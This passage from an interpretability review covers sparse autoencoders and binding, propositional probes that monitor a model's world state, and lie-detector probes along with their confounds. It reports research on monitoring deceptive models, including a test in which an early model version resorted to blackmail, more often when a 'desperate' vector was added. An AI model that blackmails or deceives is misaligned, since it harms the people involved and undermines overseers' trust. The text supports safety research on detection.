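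The score of 0.195 looks like the most striking failure, but it is the hardest to interpret. Since the address is a sum, an ideal SAE would have one latent for each entity and one for each relation, and none for the combinations. If the 1,000 combinations came from 100 entities and 10 equally common relations, Alice's latent would be active for all ten of her relations. As a detector of "Alice, lives-in" it would have perfect recall and a precision of one in ten, which gives an F1 of

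2 × 1 × 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.18.

So an ideal dictionary would score about as low as the real one did. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) illustrates the general problem with bird concepts. "Yellow head" and "yellow crown" may share a latent for "yellow" and differ in a second one, and a score that matches each concept to a single latent can't capture this combination.

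The scores for entities and relations are better evidence of a failure. An ideal dictionary would reach 1 on both, and a probe could read both perfectly from the same activations, but the best latents reached only 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations. The write-up does not describe this as a full case of dark matter, since the SAEs did recover parts of the structure.

The model is also tiny, and its facts all follow one rigid format in which a comma holds each address. Large language models combine several retrieval methods. The study also trained SAEs of only one size and sparsity level. It shows that an SAE can reconstruct a binding code well and still describe it badly, but we don't know how often this happens in large models.

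### Order in the strength of a latent

Some relational information disappears only because researchers reduce each latent to "active" or "inactive". *Order by Scale* (2025) examined a small transformer that has to compress two items into one vector and then copy them in order. The model weights the items differently, rather than using the separate matrix for each position that Wattenberg and Viégas had suggested. In simplified form, *x* followed by *y* becomes 2*x* + *y*, and the reverse order becomes *x* + 2*y*. *Order by Scale* presents this as a challenge to the view that features are either on or off.

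An SAE trained on that model could show the order, but only in how strongly its latents were active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) describes one latent whose activity tracked how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second, with a correlation of 0.81. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004. Scaling that one latent swapped the two items in 50% of all outputs, and in 78% of those where it was active. Like the enhanced firing rates that Roelfsema proposes for the brain, this code depends on the strength of a response, so a list of active latents would not show the order.

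### Combinations that the penalty creates

An SAE can also make the reverse mistake and learn a latent for a combination that the model doesn't treat as a unit. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) traced this to the sparsity penalty. Suppose "green" and "circle" are directions of length one at right angles, and both are present with strength 1. Two separate latents add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activation equally well with an activity of only √2 ≈ 1.41. If the two features often occur together, the SAE can lower its penalty by adding a "green circle" latent, perhaps leaving a rare feature without one.

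Till thinks this explains why SAEs trained on language models contain so many specialised latents, such as separate ones for "the" in mathematical and physics writing. The model may represent only the word and the topic. Wattenberg and Viégas mention similar latents, for prepositions in scientific texts and in discussions of poetry, as possible signs that a model binds by multiplication. We can't tell from the latents alone which explanation is right.

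Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, using data whose true features they knew. Each example combined two features, like one of two colours with one of two shapes, and a small model compressed the four features into two dimensions. The SAEs almost always learned the four combinations instead of the four features. When 75% of the examples contained only one feature, the SAEs found the true features more often, but not reliably. Till had proposed an extra penalty on latents that point in similar directions, but it did not help.

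A commenter objected that the SAE had succeeded by learning the combinations, since those were what it received. Anders saw the point but replied that researchers use SAEs to find the underlying features. The objection has some force when every example is a pair, but less when most are not. The tiny dataset also favours combinations, because it has only four, the same as the number of features. With ten colours and ten shapes, there would be 20 features and 100 combinations. Each combination would be rare, and Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to do better in that case. In synthetic data with 70 features, Bolik and colleagues found that sufficiently wide SAEs mostly behaved as they should, activating roughly the same latents for two features together as for each alone.

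A latent for a combination of features can make it look as if a model has solved the binding problem when it hasn't. Suppose a model adds up all its features, so that a red square with a blue circle produces the same vector as a blue square with a red circle. An SAE with a latent for each coloured shape can describe that vector as "red square, blue circle" with a sparsity penalty of 2.83, compared with 4 for the separate features. Because the SAE gives the same output for the same input, it will also describe the second scene as "red square, blue circle". That description is an illusory conjunction, since the model represented no pairing at all. A latent labelled "the assistant is lying" could arise in the same way if most lies in the SAE's training data came from assistants.

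### Yellow shovels

Bolik and colleagues also tested SAEs on ordinary language, mainly with the small model Gemma 3 270M. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active at "shovel" in "This is a shovel" should stay active in "This is a yellow shovel", with some for "yellow" added. The researchers built 200 such sequences with up to five adjectives each and recorded which of the noun's original latents dropped out. The active latents changed more than the small changes in meaning would suggest, and the researchers concluded that latents don't simply add up outside idealised settings.

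This test is unfair to SAEs that allow only a fixed number of active latents, because each new one displaces an old one. In other SAEs, a lost latent has at least two possible causes. The SAE may have switched to a more specific latent to reduce its sparsity penalty, or the model itself may represent "shovel" differently after an adjective, as it would if it bound the adjective and noun by multiplication. In a related distortion called absorption, a specific latent replaces a general one, leaving the general one inactive. *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* derives this effect from the sparsity penalty for a simplified SAE. An auditor therefore can't treat an inactive "deception" latent as evidence that the model isn't representing deception.

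### Tracing which latents match

Kamath and colleagues address the missing links between lists by working out which latents cause one token to attend to another. An attention head's score for a pair of positions is *x*_qᵀW*x*_k, where *x*_q is the activation at the position doing the looking, *x*_k is the one at the position it might read from, and W combines the head's query and key weights. If an SAE writes the two activations as Σ *aᵢuᵢ* and Σ *bⱼuⱼ*, then, apart from constant terms and reconstruction error,

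score = Σᵢⱼ *aᵢbⱼ*(*uᵢ*ᵀW*uⱼ*).

Each term belongs to one pair of latents, and the largest terms show what the head is matching.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Sue" when a text about visiting Aunt Mary Sue later broke off at "Aunt Mary". "Mary" at the end of the text matched "token after Mary" at the word "Sue", and a latent for names of aunts and uncles matched its counterpart there. The crossed pairs, such as "Mary" with the aunt-name latent, contributed little. Separate lists of what was active at each word would not have shown which items matched. In a similar text about Aunt Sally, the researchers removed the aunt-name latent from what the relevant attention heads could match at "Sally", and the model suggested generic names for an aunt instead.

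In another test, the model had to answer whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and others did so when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". This nearly tests binding, but the model could use stored facts about bananas rather than a pairing given in the text. Kamath and colleagues left the binding of entities to future work.

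The method has the same weaknesses as its dictionary, so if an address is spread over many unclear latents, the match will be too. In one case, reconstruction error hid how the model had worked out which answer was correct. The scores also don't fully explain where a head attends, because positions compete for its attention and the method doesn't automatically identify the latents that kept the head from attending elsewhere. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates similar matches from the weights alone, which covers every pair of latents but doesn't show whether a given pair ever occurs in a real text.

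Researchers can also look for the matching signal without an SAE. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* compares cases in which a query and a key share a property, such as their place in a list, with cases in which they don't. The average difference reveals the directions that carry the match. In Llama 3.1-8B, an attention head usually used two or three dimensions for order and nine or ten for the identity of the queried word. Swapping both signals between two positions moved most of the head's attention from one to the other, while swapping random directions had almost no effect.

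However, the researcher must know beforehand which property to compare. *AlignSAE* (2025) has the same limitation, since it reserves a labelled latent for each relation that the researchers name before training and leaves the rest of the dictionary free. These tools suit an auditor who already wants to know who lied to whom. An ordinary SAE can turn up a concept that nobody thought to look for, but the auditor has to work out separately whom it concerns.

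## Reading propositions from a model to monitor it

A monitor that detects "Alice", "Bob", "Laos" and "Peru" is more useful if it can also report LivesIn(Alice, Laos). Feng, Russell and Steinhardt built such a monitor in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024). It reads these statements, called propositions, from a model's activations as the model processes a text. They hoped the propositions would match the text even when the model's answers did not.

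Each of their texts gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, so a complete list has six propositions. The words came from fixed lists of 60 names, 16 countries, 14 occupations and 41 foods. The main model was Tulu-2-13b, which has 13 billion parameters and 40 layers.

### From activations to statements

The monitor first finds the names and attributes. To get a direction for each country, Feng and colleagues averaged the layer-20 activations that represent it and subtracted the average over all countries. At every token, the country probe takes the inner product of the activation with each direction. It outputs the country with the highest value if that value exceeds a threshold, and nothing otherwise. Similar probes find names, occupations and foods.

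The monitor then scores how well each attribute goes with each name. The score relies on binding ID vectors, the tags that mark which entity and attribute belong together:

score(*s*, *t*) = *z*ₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ *z*ₜ.

Here *z*ₛ and *z*ₜ are the layer-15 activations at two tokens, the columns of U are 50 directions that should carry the tags, and S weights the directions. Multiplying by Uᵀ discards everything in the 5,120-dimensional activation outside those directions, so "Alice" and "Laos" should get a high score only if their tags match. The monitor assigns each attribute to the name with the highest score. It always turns a country into a LivesIn statement and an occupation into a WorksAs statement, so it doesn't detect the relation itself.

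To find the 50 directions, the researchers first erased the pairing. They moved the tags of the two names to the midpoint between them and did the same for the two countries, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then asked which small changes would restore the pairing. One change adds *x* to the first name's activation and subtracts it from the second's, and the other does the same to the countries with *y*. Separating the names alone achieves nothing while the countries share a tag. Separating both helps if *x* and *y* match, and exchanges the countries if one of them has the wrong sign. The average probability of a correct answer should therefore be roughly

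F(*x*, *y*) = 0.5 + *x*ᵀH*y*,

where the matrix H records which changes to a name work together with which changes to a country. The researchers calculated H from the second derivatives of F and kept its 50 strongest directions.

### How accurate were the statements?

Feng and colleagues built the monitor from simple template sentences. They tested it on new template texts, on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same kind of facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model directly about each person.

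They also tested two settings that induced the model to answer unfaithfully, one through its prompt and the other through fine-tuning. Exact match is the share of texts for which the monitor's list of propositions was completely right. Overlap is the number of correct propositions divided by the number of different propositions across the monitor's list and the true list. If the monitor assigns one of the six attributes to the wrong person, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

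| Text and setting | Probes: exact match | Probes: overlap | Asking: exact match | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Templates, misleading prompt | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Stories, misleading prompt | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Spanish, misleading prompt | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
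| Spanish, after fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Many of the errors on stories and Spanish texts came from the first step. On stories, the separate probes found exactly the right names in 99% of texts, countries in 92%, occupations in 88% and foods in 85%. If their errors were independent, all four would succeed on about 68% of stories, so even perfect binding would not have raised the exact-match score much above that. The same calculation gives 35% for Spanish. The researchers also chose the probes' thresholds using separate stories and translations, so the results don't measure only transfer from templates.

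The misleading prompt barely affected the probes, which is good evidence that the model still represented the facts correctly. But a model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly needs the right facts to avoid them, so the result is less informative about a model that has misunderstood the text. Asking the model is also a weak baseline for the probes here, because the same prompt affects its answers.

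After fine-tuning, the lists were mostly right (an overlap of 0.68), but fewer than one in ten was completely right. That might be accurate enough to reveal that the model's answers contradict its own representation of the text, but it would not be enough for an auditor who needs one particular statement to be right.

Another test used 400 texts that stated two people's occupations and genders. Both the binding score and the model's answers were less accurate when the text contradicted a stereotype, but the score was much less biased. Feng and colleagues conclude that stereotypes affect both how the model pairs the words and how it answers. A monitor reads the model's pairing, so it can avoid bias introduced during answering but not bias in the pairing itself. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* uses the same test and suggests that its row-and-column code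 could also be used to monitor bindings.

### A subspace that passed the swap test

Feng and colleagues also tried to find the binding directions more directly, using distributed alignment search, an optimisation method that looks for a subspace with a chosen effect on the answer. They looked for a subspace in which swapping the components of two people's activations would swap their countries. The search succeeded for the first two people in a text.

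The subspace did not work in the monitor. With 50 directions from the search, exact match was 0.00 on templates, 0.01 on stories and 0.00 in Spanish. Overlap was between 0.34 and 0.39, compared with 0.33 for a monitor that found every attribute but gave them all to one person, which would get three out of nine different propositions right.

A one-dimensional example shows how a subspace can pass the swap test and still fail in the monitor. Suppose Alice, who lives in Laos, has the value 1 along the direction, and Bob, who lives in Peru, has the value 3. If the model uses these values as tags, exchanging them exchanges the two people's countries. But suppose Laos has the value 2 and Peru 4. Multiplying the values gives these scores:

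| | Laos | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 4 |
| Bob | 6 | 12 |

The monitor would assign both countries to Bob. A successful swap only requires the subspace to contain the difference between the two people's tags, but the monitor also needs each person's tag to resemble the right country's tag.

The researchers give a different reason for distrusting such a search: it can only capture the tags in its training texts. This fits the finding that the subspace did not work for exchanging the second and third people in a longer text. It doesn't fully explain the failure on templates, because those texts had only two people, though they also contained foods and occupations that the search had not used.

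### Word order and a third person

The tags in language models mostly follow the order in which a text mentions things, so a good test needs texts where that order doesn't match the meaning. Feng and colleagues used texts that introduced two friends, Alice and Bob, and then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". The monitor got both countries right in 44% of these cases. Guessing would give 25%, and matching the first name with the first country would give 0%. The researchers infer that the binding directions encode both order and meaning. Longer descriptions between a name and its country made no difference.

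In 78% of the failures, the monitor assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring it to give each person one country raised accuracy to 76%. That rule would be risky in an audit, because one speaker may have told both lies in a conversation.

Another limit is that the binding score did not clearly separate the second and third people in texts about three. The researchers could still swap the third person's pairing with another's using the directions from H, which they had calculated from texts about two people. They suggest that the 50 directions may include some unrelated to binding or omit some that are related, and that their methods may be too noisy for more than two people. All the accuracy figures in the table come from texts about two people.

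### Whose trait is it?

Unlike a name such as "Alice", "I" refers to the user in one turn and to the assistant in the next, so a monitor of conversations has to work out whose trait a feature describes. The trait slots in Qwen3-32B follow the current and previous character or speaker, even in self-descriptions, so neither the user nor the assistant has a fixed slot. Bogdan and Lindsey found no special treatment of self-descriptions in Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen3-235B either.

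The user and assistant differed slightly in that traits the user described remained readable for longer. Conversations also produced a slot for characters that the same speaker had described earlier, but these additional slots varied between model families. Researchers usually label sparse autoencoder latents from the text around their strongest activations. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that this method could miss that a latent concerns the previous character.

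Emotions follow a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the leading models when Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, then estimated directions for 171 emotions in each of four situations.

| | During the human's turn | During the assistant's turn |
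|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two sets of "present speaker" directions were very similar, as were the two sets of "other speaker" directions, but the present-speaker directions were nearly at right angles to the other-speaker ones. The pattern was the same when the speakers were called Person 1 and Person 2. A probe for the assistant's desperation, trained on the assistant's turns, would therefore probably also respond to a desperate user during the user's own turn.

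Checking whose turn it is doesn't fully solve the problem. The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues first derived from short stories resembled the "present speaker" directions. If the assistant writes about a desperate character, the "desperate" vector may be active during the assistant's turn even though the desperation is the character's. When a text contrasted two people's emotions and later mentioned one of the people again, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in later layers. In another test, the "terrified" vector responded to a user who cheerfully reported taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller. The researchers attribute this to the model's assessment of the situation, since the user had expressed no fear.

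These vectors also affect what the assistant does, so an auditor can't dismiss them as being only about characters. In one test scenario, an early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of a particular speaker's emotion. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which speakers expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. On held-out dialogues, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. The researchers suggest that the model may instead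 use attention to earlier tokens to look up a speaker's emotion when needed.

### Lie detectors and the characters a model plays

Lie detection probes face the same difficulty when a model plays a character who sincerely believes something false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing 15 such characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, gave true answers as ordinary assistants and false answers in character.

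In this arrangement, a probe can succeed by detecting the character's prompt rather than whether the answer is true. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a further test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer followed it. For example, the model had to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives the AUROC scores of three earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer as more truthful than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

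| How the probe works | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks "Did you lie?" afterwards | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Trained on true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The earlier probes had apparently learned to detect obedience to instructions as well as truth, or even instead of it. The new probe's training data separated truth from obedience by including instructions to answer falsely, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. But it also scored at least 0.90 in all three models on the characters, which it had not been trained on. Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the tests for known confounds, but only 0.17 when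 both answers followed the character's prompt.

Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the character it is playing would believe the answer. This definition suits a monitor that looks for false content, but the new probe is still not a detector of deception by the assistant. If a user asks for a scene with a flat-earther, the character is sincere and the assistant isn't deceiving anyone, so a monitor for deception needs a separate signal for who is making the claim. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) addresses a related question, whether a model merely plays a role or has taken on its beliefs.

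A deception probe can also respond to another model's behaviour. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and read GLM's activations. A probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.98. GLM had not written the deceptive text, so the probe's response alone isn't evidence that GLM was deceiving anyone. But GLM might have processed the transcripts as its own earlier actions, so we can't tell whether it represented the deceiver as itself or as another agent. Despite the high AUROC, the probe caught only 19% of the transcripts with falsification at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of neutral turns.

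*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to isolating a model's own lies. The researchers kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint that pushed it towards another answer, and sampled until they had both an honest and a deceptive response to the same prompt. Identifying the lie requires knowing what the model answered without the hint, which the transcript doesn't show, so a probe that only recognised descriptions of deception in a text should fail. The evaluation also included real answers on politically censored topics by Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model than Tulu-2-13b.

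When researchers build a probe, the prompts they use can matter more than their other choices. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 71% of the differences in performance. Probes matched to a particular kind of deception also did considerably better than the best general-purpose probe.

### Who plans to deceive whom?

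Lie detectors output a score, which doesn't state who is lying to whom. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) examined whether a monitor with more readable output could distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model". Wes Gurnee and colleagues had identified a small part of the residual stream that researchers can translate into a list of words, but left open whether it also records who does what to whom.

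The test sentences described ordinary pairs, such as a doctor treating a nurse or a nurse treating a doctor. Each model processed 2,400 sentences that varied in word order and grammar, so a probe couldn't rely on which person came first. Guessing would identify the roles correctly 50% of the time. Using activations from the end of the sentence, probes achieved the following accuracies.

| What the probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
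|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Readable part | 59% | 57% | 57% |
| Random part of the same size | 64% | 59% | 59% |

A monitor that reads only the word list would miss most of this information. But an auditor could do less with the whole activation than the 98–99% suggests, because each probe was tested on the same pair of people it was trained on. A probe trained on the whole activation for two pairs was right only 28% of the time on a third. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this reversal to how they set up the probes. At the token for the person in question, accuracy on a new pair was 59% to 64%. So a probe trained on doctors and nurses can't yet be trusted to identify whether the user or the assistant is the deceiver.

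The readable part may still matter for binding in some models. Removing its ten most active directions at a person's token lowered Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on who did what from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions caused almost no specific damage. The other two models showed no reliable effect of this kind. Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only one trained to follow instructions and was also larger than the other Gemma model, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

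None of these later studies turns a large model's activations into complete propositions about a real conversation. Feng and colleagues tested their monitor only on Tulu-2-13b and the similar Llama-2-13b-chat. They mention roles and changing facts as extensions. The monitor also cannot express negation. If a text says that Alice has never lived in Laos, the monitor would presumably still report LivesIn(Alice, Laos), because it finds a name and a country and has to pair them.

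To detect deception, a monitor would also have to read propositions inside other propositions. If an assistant tells a user that a faulty program works, the monitor has to distinguish three propositions: the program is faulty, the user believes it works, and the assistant wants the user to believe it works. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that models might keep such perspectives in separate slots, but they tested only simple traits.
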